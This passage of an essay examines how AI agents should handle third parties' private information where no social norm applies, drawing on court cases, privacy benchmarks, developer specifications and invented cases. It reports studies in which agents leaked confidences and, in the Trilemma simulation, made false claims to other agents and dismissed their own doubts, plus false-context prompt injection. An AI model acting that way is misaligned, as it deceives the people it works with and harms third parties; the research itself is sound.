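That rule has a flaw that would be serious for agents. It applies "at least" where the technology is not in general public use, and Stevens called this perverse because the threat to privacy grows as a device spreads. If all of Daniel's friends had agents that could detect illness in his messages, he would have more reason to object than if only one friend did.

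The amount of location data was decisive in the Supreme Court's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies obtained records of the antennas that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records contained 12,898 location points over 127 days, or about 101 a day.

The government compared the phone location records to bank records and dialled telephone numbers. In two cases from the 1970s, one of them *Smith v. Maryland*, the Court had held that customers who give such information to a company take the risk that it will reach the police. The resemblance is close, since phone companies also keep location records for their own business. But the majority rejected the analogy because the two reasons behind the earlier rulings did not apply. Bank slips and dialled numbers reveal a limited amount, while months of locations can reveal a person's family, religion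 and illnesses. Nobody really chooses to share those locations either, because a phone logs them without its owner doing anything and people can hardly manage without one.

The majority preferred to compare the phone records to GPS tracking of a car, which five justices had already considered a search in 2012. Following a suspect for weeks used to take so many officers that police seldom did it, and people relied on this practical obscurity. Phone records made tracking cheap, covered everyone with a phone, and let police retrace the movements of someone they hadn't suspected at the time.

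In June 2026, the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to much less data in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had obtained two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements from Google, which logged its users' phones about every two minutes. The government pointed to a 1983 case in which officers had followed a car for hours using a radio beeper. The majority replied that a beeper was rudimentary and that the earlier case involved only public roads, while people carry phones into homes and clinics. It also gave weight to the fact that the police could pick their two hours from a record of everywhere he had been. The Court held that obtaining the data was a search and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant had made it reasonable.

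An agent's disclosure can be similarly short, but the agent could write "Daniel may have dementia" only because it had fifteen years of messages to choose from. People send messages expecting a friend to read them one at a time and mostly forget them. The norm that lets the friend read them depends on that expectation, and an agent violates it by analysing all the messages together.

These cases also show how much people who use this method can disagree. The justices split five to four in both *Kyllo* and *Carpenter*. In *Chatrie*, Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked why two hours of digital tracking should differ from two hours of an officer following the suspect. He reasoned from property instead. Someone who gives a valet the car keys still owns the car, and in his view Chatrie still owned the location data that Google stored for him. That analogy would help an agent's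 user more than it would help Daniel, whose messages are in somebody else's account.

Courts also have advantages that an agent lacks. They hear from both sides, take months to decide, and explain their rulings, which a higher court can overturn. The Fourth Amendment also restrains the state, which can imprison people. An agent can therefore borrow the courts' way of comparing cases more safely than it can borrow their rulings.

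### Whether models can do it

Researchers have tested parts of this method on language models, mostly describing a flow and applying a known norm. In *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, an early attempt from Google, Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024) had models fill in web forms for invented people. Before sharing an item of information, the model filled in an "information flow card" with the features of the flow, such as its recipient and purpose, and then judged whether the item was necessary.

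When the researchers only told Gemini Ultra to leave out anything inappropriate, it filled in 21% of the fields it should have left blank. With the card and step-by-step reasoning, that fell to 1%, and the share of necessary fields it filled correctly rose from 79% to 87%. But most of the improvement in privacy came from the separate check, since a supervisor that answered only yes or no for each field, without a card, reduced the leaks to 3%.

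Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes two projects from 2025. In one, researchers first prompted models to reason about which details a task needed. They then used reinforcement learning, training that rewarded the models for completing tasks with appropriate information and penalized them for disclosing anything inappropriate. They tested four small open models on PrivacyLens, a benchmark for agents that handle private details. Another model rated the answers' helpfulness, with a maximum score of 3.

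| Model | Leaks before | Leaks with prompting | Leaks after training | Helpfulness before | With prompting | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

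Training reduced leaks by 17 to 19 percentage points in three of the models and left them about as helpful as before. It did not help Llama, which leaked least before training but was also the least helpful. After training, the other three still leaked in about a third of cases.

The other project, PrivacyChecker, needs no training. It uses one prompt to have a model list each flow's parameters and decide whether to allow the flow. This reduced GPT-4o's leaks from 33% to 8%. It worked less well on harder tasks, reducing leaks from 28.6% to 16.7% when OpenAI's o3 model used three live tools, including email.

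These models are well behind current ones. PrivacyFlow, the 2026 system by Staab and colleagues that plans disclosures in advance, used newer models and a more elaborate procedure:

1. Rate how sensitive each item is, and note whether it is about to leave the setting it came from.
2. Plan the task, recording who created each item, for what purpose, and what each recipient already knows.
3. Simulate what each recipient could infer from the new items combined with that knowledge.
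4. Check each flow against the norms of the setting it came from.
5. Approve the plan, revise it, block it or ask the user.

The simulation can find leaks that a search for sensitive words would miss. In a pilot study, for instance, a meeting agenda revealed a confidential audit to the manager under review because it mentioned deviations from a procedure and plans to fix them.

Across six models, PrivacyFlow reduced the share of tasks with a detected leak by 53% to 80%. GPT-5.4's share, for example, fell from 16.6% to 4.9%. PrivacyFlow also made the models somewhat less useful, and Gemini 3.8 Flash took nearly four times as long to run.

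Staab and colleagues traced 200 of that model's remaining failures and found that 90% began in the first two stages, before the system compared the flow with any norm. In one case, an agent treated a customs broker's general request for technical specifications as permission to send a secret formula. Reasoning by analogy would also have failed here, because it would have started from a false description of what the broker was entitled to.

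Some models also avoided making the judgement themselves by asking a simulated user. GPT-5.4 did this in 89% of tasks, compared with 3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Counting every approved request as a success raised the share of task sequences that GPT-5.4 completed acceptably from 70% to 98%. But the simulated user approved nearly everything, so this increase is weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

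### The step that the tests leave out

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that most research of this kind applies only half of contextual integrity, because it checks information flows against norms but does not evaluate whether a breach is legitimate. None of the nine language model studies they examined, including the one by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, made that evaluation.

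They also found that all nine used substitutes for norms, such as laws, survey answers or a general instruction to share as little as possible. Laws are imperfect substitutes because a legal act, such as photographing a stranger on a train, can still violate someone's privacy. Surveys record what people prefer, which can differ from the norm. For example, a patient may want an infection kept private even though the doctor has to report it.

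Microsoft's leak rates come from PrivacyLens, one of the nine. The later PrivacyFlow goes somewhat further by weighing the risk of a disclosure against its usefulness. This resembles the first layer of Nissenbaum's evaluation, which compares people's interests, but none of PrivacyFlow's five stages covers political values or the purposes of the social setting.

This research is still useful, because most of an agent's errands do have norms, and an agent that tells a landlord about a suspended nursing licence isn't ready for harder questions. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also say that the existing work isn't obsolete. But their criticism matters especially for norm gaps, because all these benchmarks need an answer key. In PrivacyFlow's benchmark, each sensitive fact comes with a list of the people who may know it. To include Daniel's case, the researchers would have to decide beforehand whether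 his friend belonged on the list, and a model's score would then measure how often it agreed with them. Even full marks on all of these tests wouldn't show how a model would behave where people have no settled answer.

The 2024 study by Ghalebikesabi and colleagues came closest to including such cases. Eight people judged whether each kind of information was necessary for each kind of form, and they left nearly a third of the combinations unsettled. Adding legal rules reduced this to about a quarter. For these combinations, the researchers counted "ask the user" as the correct answer. Gemini Ultra tended to be less certain where the people disagreed more. This is modest evidence that a model can detect when a norm is missing or disputed, though the test didn't require the model to work out what to do next.

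The study also treated a flow as appropriate only if at least one norm allowed it and none forbade it. An agent that followed this definition would withhold by default, refusing every flow in a norm gap, even though it had filled in a card and appeared to reason about the case.

Models' verdicts can also depend on wording. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu cite their own earlier finding that answers about the same flow changed when they paraphrased the question or reordered the options. Their complaint that other researchers ignored this is a little unfair to Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, who compared results across rewordings of the same form. Sensitivity to wording is still a serious problem for analogical reasoning, because a verdict that changes with the phrasing can't be based on the reason behind a norm.

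Researchers could test whether a model responds to the right features of a case, even if they don't know the right verdict. They could reword Daniel's case, or change his name and the restaurant, and see whether the verdict stays the same. Then they could change something that matters, for example by having Daniel ask his own agent to read the messages, and see whether the verdict changes. A model that passed might still reach bad conclusions.

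### Convenient analogies and false contexts

An agent trained to complete tasks may favour whichever analogy lets it finish. If the couple hiring Elena want a thorough report, the agent can compare itself to an investigator and include the forum posts, but if they want a quick booking, it can compare itself to a secretary and check nothing. Almost any disclosure resembles something people already do, so reasoning by analogy could justify decisions the agent has already made. Agents built on the same model would also tend to choose the same convenient analogy, and might copy one another's disclosures.

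Lawyers choose convenient analogies too, but in court an opponent offers a different one and the judge works for neither side. An agent can imitate this by finding the strongest analogy the data subject would offer, comparing it with its own, and identifying the difference that makes one fit better. Elena would compare the search to an employer reading her diary. The couple's agent would have to explain why a reference check is the closer match, and it couldn't do that for the forum posts. If neither analogy clearly fits better, the agent should go on to the three-layer evaluation, and withhold the information if the possible harm to the third party is much greater than the benefit.

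Having a separate model argue the data subject's side would be better still, because a model that writes both arguments can make the opposing one weak. PrivacyFlow already separates the stage that checks a plan from the stage that writes it. However, two copies of one model may share blind spots, so using a separate model makes a self-serving analogy less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A hostile party can also supply a false context that makes a forbidden flow of information look legitimate. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that rules strict enough to prevent this will block some genuine requests. Banks face the same trade-off. A clerk who gets an unusual request by phone may hang up and call the customer back on the number in the bank's records. This delays some honest customers, but banks accept that when a lot of money is at stake.

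An analogy can help an agent decide what to check. Suppose the agent would share Priya's number with Tom only if she had agreed. The decision then depends on her agreement, so the agent should confirm it with Priya rather than take Tom's word for it.

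## Who may set a norm where none exists

Agents built on the same model tend to decide alike, so an agent deciding whether to share a person's information with its user is in effect applying a policy. That policy can follow an existing norm if there is one. Otherwise, whoever trains the model chooses a rule that affects millions of people, most of whom will never hear about it.

### The same decision in every inbox

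Suppose that in one year, 100,000 people each come to suspect that a friend has dementia. Some would speak to the friend, some to the friend's spouse, and some would say nothing. They would see how each choice turned out and talk about it, and over time a rough rule might form. This is roughly how people learned to tell callers when they're on speakerphone.

If 100,000 agents built on one model must each decide whether to tell their users something or stay silent, they may all tell them. Nobody then finds out how silence would have worked, and if telling is a mistake, the agents may make it thousands of times before anyone notices. Rewording a case can change a model's verdict, but people learn little from variation that nobody intended or recorded.

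Uniformity could also help Daniel. He can't predict which of his friends will gossip, but if every major developer announced that its agents never pass on suspicions about people's health, he could rely on that when he wrote to them.

Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* (October 2026) calls for agents that understand contextual norms and act within them. But Jenkins and colleagues point out that agents also help shape the settings in which people expect those norms to apply. Where no norm exists, an agent's own behaviour may create the norm meant to constrain it.

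### How a practice can justify itself

Since 1967, American courts have asked whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A well-known weakness of this test is that a government or company can remove the protection it gives by intruding so often that people stop expecting privacy.

The Supreme Court acknowledged the problem in a footnote to *Smith v. Maryland*. It imagined the government announcing on national television that it would start entering homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court said judges should in that case ask what protection people ought to have.

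Contextual integrity has a similar weakness because it starts from entrenched norms, and a norm gap makes the weakness worse. The process could go like this:

1. No norm covers telling a user about a friend's apparent illness, so the first agents to do it break no rule and few people object.
2. People hear that agents do this. Some write to their friends less openly, and others stop thinking about it.
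3. A survey finds that most people expect agents to pass on such suspicions.
4. The practice now looks like an entrenched norm, and anyone who wants agents to keep quiet has to overcome the presumption in its favour.

Daniel didn't agree to any of this. If neurologists had started telling employers about their patients, people would have objected immediately, because this would have broken a norm they already knew.

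Part of the problem is that "expect" has two meanings. Commuters may expect their train to be late, in the sense of predicting it, and still expect the railway to do better. Only the second kind of expectation is relevant to what is appropriate. A survey by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi suggests that people can be resigned to a practice, and so predict it, without approving of it. They asked 598 people about flows of information that AI had inferred or predicted about a person. Participants who felt more resigned about their digital privacy rated the flows as less appropriate, according to Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider (2026), in *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report*.

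The distinction may not last. Pupils who have used monitored school laptops since age six may never have thought of objecting. In interviews with 19 American high school students, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty found that most were comfortable with schools' ordinary use of academic data. But the students had to use the software, so some of that comfort may have been compliance.

### When agents copy other agents

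Practices might also spread among agents before people have formed any expectation. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated a discussion site modelled on Moltbook, a real forum for AI agents that gained over two million registered agents within weeks in early 2026. The simulation had 2,533 agents, each with a personality and a fictional human owner. Each agent knew about 97 details of its owner's life, including health, money and legal matters. For 25 simulated days, the agents read, posted and replied in 124 communities. They ran on three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is now an old model.

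Another model compared all of the roughly 111,000 posts and replies with the owners' profiles and flagged about 2,500 for revealing something private. Within a thread, a reply revealed something private 12.8% of the time if the previous reply had, and 1.6% of the time if it had not.

The subject of the conversation could explain much of this eightfold difference, though the agents may also have copied one another. In the community for introductions, over 16% of posts and replies revealed something private, compared with under 2% in communities about technical subjects such as memory. Replies in the same thread belong to the same community, so leaks would cluster even if the agents ignored each other. Suppose that 5% of replies are in communities with a 16% leak rate, the rest are in communities with a 1% leak rate, and no reply influences the next. The reply after a leak would then also leak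 7.9% of the time, compared with 1.6% after a clean reply.

Many of the leaks were also mild. About 1,500 of the flagged items revealed general details of identity, such as a name, but 767 concerned mental health. Priyanshu and colleagues describe their count as an upper bound, because the model that checked the items could only approximate what was appropriate.

They also placed single agents in a frozen copy of the site. In most versions of the copy, they added popular posts in which invented agents chatted about their owners. Telling the agents not to disclose private information cut the number of GPT-5's messages that leaked it from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's fell only from 2,624 to 2,102. Models evidently differ in how well they can follow an instruction when their surroundings encourage the opposite.

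An agent looking for a norm should therefore ignore what other agents do. Even if a thousand agents discussed their owners' divorces, that would not be evidence that any of the owners approved.

### What developers have written down

Developers already make these choices, because they have to train their models to do something. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the principles they train their models to follow. No document can list every possible flow of information, so a developer's most important choice for norm gaps is how its model should act when no specific rule applies.

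Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) generally favours good judgement in each case over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate new situations. It also says that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", which counts against withholding information by default. It asks Claude to give weight to the interests of third parties, but to take instructions only from Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude and its users.

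Askell and colleagues admit that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder for others to check. They favour firm rules where errors are severe, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All three conditions can hold in a norm gap. An agent can't take back what it told Daniel's friends, nobody has a good test of its judgement in such cases, and a user can invent a context. Anthropic's criteria would therefore support a firm rule against some disclosures about third parties.

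OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on explicit defaults and a chain of command. OpenAI's instructions outrank those of a business that builds on the model, which outrank the user's. The model should ask clarifying questions when a sensitive action depends on what the user wants, and do nothing only in the narrow case where two of its most basic rules conflict. OpenAI argues that a model's behaviour would be harder to predict if it had to derive everything from general principles as it went along.

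Third parties are hard to place in a chain of command. One of OpenAI's central commitments is to safeguard "individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI", but Daniel hasn't interacted with an AI. OpenAI's general aim of minimising harm could still protect him. OpenAI also warns against sharing inaccurate and damaging information about people, which would cover a false suspicion of dementia but not a true one.

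By default, instructions in the emails and web pages that an agent reads have no authority over it. This is a sensible defence against strangers who try to control the agent by sending it commands. But it also means that if Daniel writes "please keep this to yourself" in an email, the agent doesn't have to obey him. It should still treat his request as evidence of the terms on which he shared the information.

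OpenAI gives businesses broad freedom to set their own rules, partly because it trusts that those that restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. Competition may well protect users, but it does little for Daniel, who isn't a customer and so can't switch to another business.

Developers have some claim to set provisional rules because they know what their models can do, publish their principles, and can correct mistakes quickly. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "help shape". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a document that changes with community feedback. But people who don't know that an agent has read their messages are unlikely to send feedback. Developers also earn money from agents that do more for their users. Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider report a concern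 raised at the June 2026 symposium, in a discussion whose panel included Nissenbaum, that the word "agent" can hide such commercial interests.

### Asking the public

Researchers can also ask people which flows they would accept. They usually describe one flow in full, then change one parameter at a time to see which changes affect the answers. A survey about Daniel's case might use these versions.

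| Parameter changed | What the participant reads |
|---|---|
| None | An agent tells its user that a friend's messages suggest dementia |
| Sender | Another friend tells the user the same thing |
| Recipient | The agent tells the friend's wife |
| Subject | The agent tells its user that the user's own messages suggest dementia |
| Information type | The agent tells its user that the friend seems to be in debt |
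| Transmission principle | The agent tells its user, and the friend had agreed to this in advance |

Surveying people about information flows can be quick and cheap. In 2018, Noah Apthorpe and colleagues had 1,731 Americans rate 3,840 flows of information from smart home devices. The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800.

Recent surveys have applied the method to AI. In one, Shore Ingber and Andalibi varied the recipient, the type of information and how far into the future an AI's output extended. People found sharing outputs about the present or near future more acceptable than sharing predictions about the distant future, especially predictions about identity or major life events. The recipients were advertisers, government agencies, technology firms and medical teams, so the results don't show what people think of an agent telling a friend. But they suggest that an agent might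 need a stricter rule for sharing a prediction that Daniel will develop dementia in ten years than for sharing a suspicion that he has it now.

In another survey, Ece Gumusel and Madelyn Sanfilippo presented 500 people with 96 scenarios involving language models, and the answers varied substantially from person to person. An average of such answers isn't a shared rule. If half the participants would let an agent speak about Daniel and half wouldn't, the survey shows only that no norm exists.

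Norms also depend on what happens to people who follow them. Many workplaces have no rule about when employees should tell others that they used AI for a task. A team at George Washington University surveyed 600 people on this question, partly because of evidence that colleagues think less of workers who admit to using AI. That penalty could make secrecy the norm even if most people favoured openness.

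When surveys set the norm, the majority can also outvote the people with the most to lose. Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte argued in 2020 that analyses based on norms can miss the concerns of vulnerable people. Most people might see no harm in an agent that works out where a photograph was taken, but a woman hiding from a violent partner would. Martin and Nissenbaum, who ran some of the best-known surveys of this kind, call popular opinion "but one determinant" of legitimate expectations.

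### Regulators and standards bodies

Legislators and regulators can protect people who have no contract with a developer, and they answer to the public in a way that companies don't. So far, however, they have mostly applied old principles to agents. For example, *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft guidelines, dated August 2026, from the Council of Europe, a body of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. The guidelines interpret a 1981 data protection treaty and create no new rights or duties. The committee responsible planned to adopt them in November 2026.

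The draft does cover the risks that come with agents' new capabilities, such as profiling people across contexts when a system connects to outside data and keeping conversations in memory indefinitely. It adds that a system may process personal data in its intermediate steps even if none appears in the input or the final output. An agent's unspoken suspicion about Daniel could therefore count as processing personal data. Companies should keep permission to read data separate from permission to send it. Before an agent does anything significant or irreversible, a person with real authority to stop it should review the action. This amounts to asking, though the reviewer is seldom the person the information is about.

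Standards bodies can't compel anyone, but they can influence agents if developers train their models to do well on their tests. On 1 October 2026 MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces widely used AI benchmarks, published the first draft of its *Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy*. Rijo (2026), in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*, reports that the draft lists 25 ways agents can mishandle personal information, grouped into five domains. The taxonomy also includes a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the harm. MLCommons has invited comments and hopes to have benchmarks based on the list in 2027.

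The working group's goal is data minimisation, meaning that an agent should use only the data it needs to do what its user intended. That would be a good rule for the reunion, because the agent can book a restaurant without telling anyone about Daniel's health. It would do less for Ruth, whose neighbour asked his agent to find out about her, because if his purpose is to learn all he can, the agent needs everything it finds.

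At the symposium, Apthorpe compared data minimisation with contextual integrity and argued that each can catch abuses that the other misses. A company can get around minimisation by defining its purpose broadly, and around contextual integrity by "context gaming", shaping what users expect, for example through misleading design, until a questionable data flow seems normal. A benchmark that tested only for minimisation would miss some of the problems that can be found by checking against norms.

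### The objection from power

If companies can shape what users expect, a theory of privacy based on social norms may favour whoever has the most influence over those norms. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis makes this objection in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), predicting that if courts adopted the theory as law, even neutral judges would gradually reduce people's privacy.

One reason is that the parties can describe the same context differently. Nissenbaum has compared using a search engine to doing research in a public library, which keeps its readers' records confidential. Google could answer that it runs an advertising business. It could also accept the comparison and argue that it may demand identification before each search, since Diamantis's local library asks for a driving licence before it issues a card. When a standard is this open to interpretation, the side with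 better lawyers tends to win.

Companies can also change their practices so slowly that nobody notices a breach. Once people have adjusted, the new practice counts as the norm under contextual integrity. Judges' mistakes add to the effect. A company can slightly alter a practice that a court wrongly forbids and try again. But when a court wrongly allows a practice, people get used to it, and an individual has no similar way to reopen the question.

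Developers of agents face a similar imbalance outside court. If an agent is too cautious, its users notice and complain, and the developer can make the next version less cautious. If an agent tells people too much about Daniel, he probably never finds out, so nobody complains. Even a developer that sincerely tried to learn from feedback would tend to make its agents share more personal information.

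Nissenbaum anticipated part of this objection. In a passage that Diamantis quotes, she conceded that her theory "appears to provide no buffer against insidious shifts in practice", but she hoped that social contexts and their norms would be robust enough to prevent them. Her better reply is the three-layer evaluation, under which a norm can be illegitimate however widely people accept it. If patients avoid doctors who pass on their secrets, the practice still harms healthcare even after everyone has got used to it.

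That answers the claim that accepted practices are beyond criticism, but not the worry about who criticises them. People usually start an evaluation because a new practice has broken an old norm, and a gradual change never gives them that reason. A powerful party can also emphasise whichever values suit it, since the evaluation doesn't rank them. However, Diamantis's argument is a prediction without court decisions to support it, and it doesn't show that any rival theory would do better. Consent, for example, already lets companies collect almost anything people will click to accept.

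Diamantis suggests giving priority to one party's view of the context, ranking the values, and banning some practices even if people get used to them. The paper acknowledges that these changes might leave little of the original theory, but developers don't have to preserve it. They could give priority to the data subject's view when that person can't complain, and forbid their agents to volunteer suspicions about third parties' health unless someone is in danger. They could publish each such rule with a review date, and consult people in Daniel's position as well as their own users. When reviewing a rule, they shouldn't treat the fact that people are used to it as a reason to keep it, since their own agents may have made it familiar.

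## The three responses compared on three cases

Until somebody sets rules for norm gaps, an agent has to withhold the information, ask, or reason from a similar case. Three invented cases show how these responses can lead to different actions. In each case, changing a single fact changes what the agent should do.

### A sister who may be pregnant

A man asks his agent to book a weekend at a vineyard for six members of his family. The family shares a calendar and a shopping list, which the agent reads to find a free date and see what people like to eat. His sister Hannah added wine to the list most weeks until August. Since then she has added folic acid and decaffeinated coffee, and the calendar shows two hospital appointments for her. The agent concludes that she is probably pregnant. Her brother can see every entry but hasn't drawn the same conclusion.

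The agent could be wrong. Doctors also recommend folic acid to women who are trying to conceive, and some people take it alongside other medicines. If Hannah has been trying for a baby without success, or has miscarried, her brother's congratulations would be painful.

If the agent withholds by default, it books the vineyard and says nothing. Hannah keeps her news to herself, but she may spend two days explaining why she isn't drinking. If she cancels instead, her brother may lose his deposit.

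Asking him is worse. "Should I plan around Hannah's pregnancy?" reveals the secret, and even "Might Hannah prefer something other than wine?" could make him wonder. Hannah would lose the chance to announce her own news, and her brother might have to pretend not to know.

To reason from a similar case, the agent can think of a dinner host who sees a friend turn down wine. The host may guess that she is pregnant but doesn't say so, because the news is hers to give and many women wait to share it until the risk of miscarriage has fallen. A considerate host makes sure there is something else to drink. The agent can likewise choose a vineyard that has good food, walks and alcohol-free tastings, and allows free cancellation.

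These arrangements could give Hannah away, just as a request for a fridge revealed a medical condition in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The agent should therefore make only arrangements it would make for any six adults. That is easy here, because somebody has to drive home from the vineyard, so any group might order alcohol-free wine, but the agent should not order it in Hannah's name.

The agent also has to be careful when it writes to the family. In a pilot study, Staab and colleagues ran an agent called OpenClaw through 240 everyday tasks and found 87 privacy failures, 67 of them in tasks the agent completed successfully. In one case, it sent out the itinerary for a family reunion and revealed relatives' health needs, a separation and a proposal.

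Group chats are riskier still. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes an agent called Liv that took part in its user's chats with friends. When a friend suggested lunch on a Friday, Liv replied that the day was open apart from a family call at 11pm. Nobody had explicitly authorised it to mention the call. Friends in several groups also tried to get gossip out of Liv, and Hannah's relatives might do the same.

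The agent shouldn't save its conclusion about Hannah, but that may not be enough to protect her. If it has saved her vitamins and appointments, it could reach the same conclusion next month while ordering groceries, which is the problem Yang and colleagues measured. Nissenbaum allows that ordinary data may sometimes warrant stricter limits because of what it can reveal, so the agent should leave Hannah's vitamins out of its long-term notes too.

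Now suppose Hannah's brother also asks for a reminder to pack his leftover isotretinoin capsules for her, because her skin has flared up. Isotretinoin is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The agent has to warn him about this risk, but it doesn't have to mention what it suspects, because pharmacists warn any woman who might take the drug, whether or not she is pregnant.

The agent can tell the brother that nobody should share these capsules, that they can seriously harm an unborn baby, and that Hannah should see a doctor about her skin. It would say the same about any woman her age, so he learns nothing about her. If he answers that she isn't pregnant, the agent can point out that women often don't know in the first weeks and decline to set the reminder.

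### A landlord who wants everything public

A landlord gives her AI agent a rental application from Owen and asks for everything public about him. The agent confirms his employer and finds an old advert, under his own name, offering his previous flat to holidaymakers. It also finds an anonymous account whose author writes about living with multiple sclerosis and mentions Owen's town, his unusual job and a half-marathon he ran. The agent estimates a 90% chance that the account is his.

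The posts are public, but nobody has published the fact that Owen wrote them, so the landlord's request doesn't cover the match.

An agent that withholds by default therefore leaves out the account, which protects Owen. But it probably leaves out the advert too, because no clear norm covers an agent finding old adverts. The landlord has a fair interest in knowing whether a tenant might let her flat to strangers.

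Asking her doesn't work, because a question like "I've found an account that may be Owen's and discusses an illness. Do you want to see it?" reveals the illness whatever she answers. Asking Owen isn't much better, because he would learn that a prospective landlord had looked into his private life, and he might feel he had to answer to get the flat. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act also generally forbids landlords to ask applicants whether they have a disability.

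The closest case with a norm is an ordinary tenant check. Landlords ask for proof of identity and income and contact previous landlords, and applicants expect this. The norm exists because landlords need to know whether a tenant will pay the rent and look after the property. The agent should report the advert because it is relevant to that, a previous landlord might well have mentioned it, and Owen can explain that he had permission. The agent should leave out the account of his illness because proof of income already shows whether he can afford the rent, and landlords don't contact applicants' doctors.

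As in Ruth's case, the agent is investigating a person rather than just looking up information. The match could also be wrong, in which case Owen might lose the flat because of a stranger's illness.

An agent can also reveal a sensitive detail by the way it leaves it out. PrivacyFlow, the system by Staab and colleagues, first tries to omit the detail, then to make it vaguer, then to mask it, and only then asks the user. It prefers omission whenever a vaguer version would still reveal the secret. In one failure, an agent wrote "medical hardship" in a message to a hospital that was owed money, and the hospital could have looked up the patient's records. Telling the landlord "I left out one account for health reasons" would reveal nearly as much about Owen.

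Instead, the agent can list what every one of its reports covers, such as identity, income and past tenancies, and add that it never reports on applicants' health or anonymous accounts.

Suppose instead that Owen asks his own agent what a landlord could find out about him. The posts and the inference are the same, but now the agent should tell him. If it withheld the match, he would still believe his account was anonymous. Asking also works if, before searching, the agent asks whether he wants to know about accounts that people could trace to him. The closest human practice is ordering your own credit report to see what lenders see. The agent should tell Owen which details identified him so that he can edit them.

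The agent first needs good evidence that the user is Owen, since a landlord could make the same request in his name. An agent that has handled Owen's email for a year can be fairly sure, but one that somebody started using this morning should look only into accounts the user can prove he controls.

### A colleague's relapse

In March, a woman asks her agent how to support Samir, a colleague who was sober for three years and has told her in confidence that he is drinking again. In November, she asks the agent to propose which of three colleagues should lead a new project. Samir led the last two projects well, but the agent still has a note about his relapse.

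The user already knows about Samir's relapse, so the agent wouldn't disclose anything new by mentioning it to her. The danger is that the agent ranks him lower because of it without saying so, and he never finds out why he didn't get the job.

Withholding by default keeps the relapse out of the written proposal, which matters because she may forward it. But the note can still affect the ranking. According to *PersistBench* (2026), evidence from assistants' hidden instructions suggests that they usually load stored memories at the start of every conversation, so the model would have the relapse in its context while comparing the candidates. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that a secret in a model's context can affect replies that never mention it, so telling the model to ignore the note is unreliable. Comparing the candidates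 in a fresh session that has the three work records and no memories would be safer.

If the agent asks the user, "Should I take Samir's drinking into account?", it tells her nothing new, but she is the wrong person to decide. Samir confided in her because he wanted support, and only he can agree to any other use of what he said. The question would also bring his relapse into a decision she might have made without considering his drinking.

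Samir's case is similar to that of a job applicant whose illness is known to a member of the interview panel because they are friends. We expect the panel member to judge the application on its merits, because applicants should compete on the same evidence and nobody should lose a job for having confided in a friend. Both reasons apply to Samir. The agent should compare the candidates' work and propose Samir if his record is the best.

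An agent also has a practical reason not to let a confidence influence its choice, because somebody may ask it to explain that choice. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which agents divided up work for their users over Slack. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had each told friends in confidence that they avoided their colleague Bob because he had harassed them. One of the two had to work with him, and another agent kept asking for reasons. An agent that tried to keep its user away from Bob couldn't be honest, keep the secret and get the work assigned as its user wanted all at once.

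Of 140 agents running on open models, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those misled the others. Forty-one of the 107 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task. The other 66 gave a true but minor reason as if it were the real one. Twenty of the 41 agents that made false claims acknowledged in their private reasoning that the claim was false, and 18 of those then found reasons to dismiss their doubt.

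Instructions to the agents helped with secrecy but not with honesty.

| Instruction about confidences | Agents that revealed the secret | Agents that misled nobody |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 38% |
| Moderate | 29% | 20% |
| Strict | 1% | 21% |

Instructing agents never to lie on the user's behalf didn't help either. Of the 100 agents given this instruction, 30 made false claims, compared with 28 of the 100 without it.

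These figures come from a single scenario that the researchers designed to force the conflict, so they don't show how often agents lie in offices. The five agents that didn't try to avoid Bob had no such conflict, because they chose the task that suited their user's experience and could truthfully give that as the reason. Similarly, an agent that ranks Samir on his work can truthfully explain its choice if the head of department asks.

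Agents shouldn't always ignore confidences, though. Alice was protecting herself from harassment, and her agent had good reason to help. It could have said that she preferred the other task and didn't want to explain why. Most of the 28 agents that avoided Bob without misleading anyone did roughly this. This approach was honest but often left the work unassigned. Only 16 of the 70 simulations ended with both tasks properly staffed.

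Suppose that in March Samir had also asked the user to keep him off long projects until the new year, and had said that she could mention this when people shared out work. The agent should then use what it remembers. Managers often act on such requests without telling the team the reason. The agent should propose someone else and remind the user of the request without mentioning the drinking. Because the request is eight months old, it should also suggest that she check with Samir. Withholding by default gives nearly the same result, since Samir has clearly permitted this use.

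### Where each response succeeds and fails

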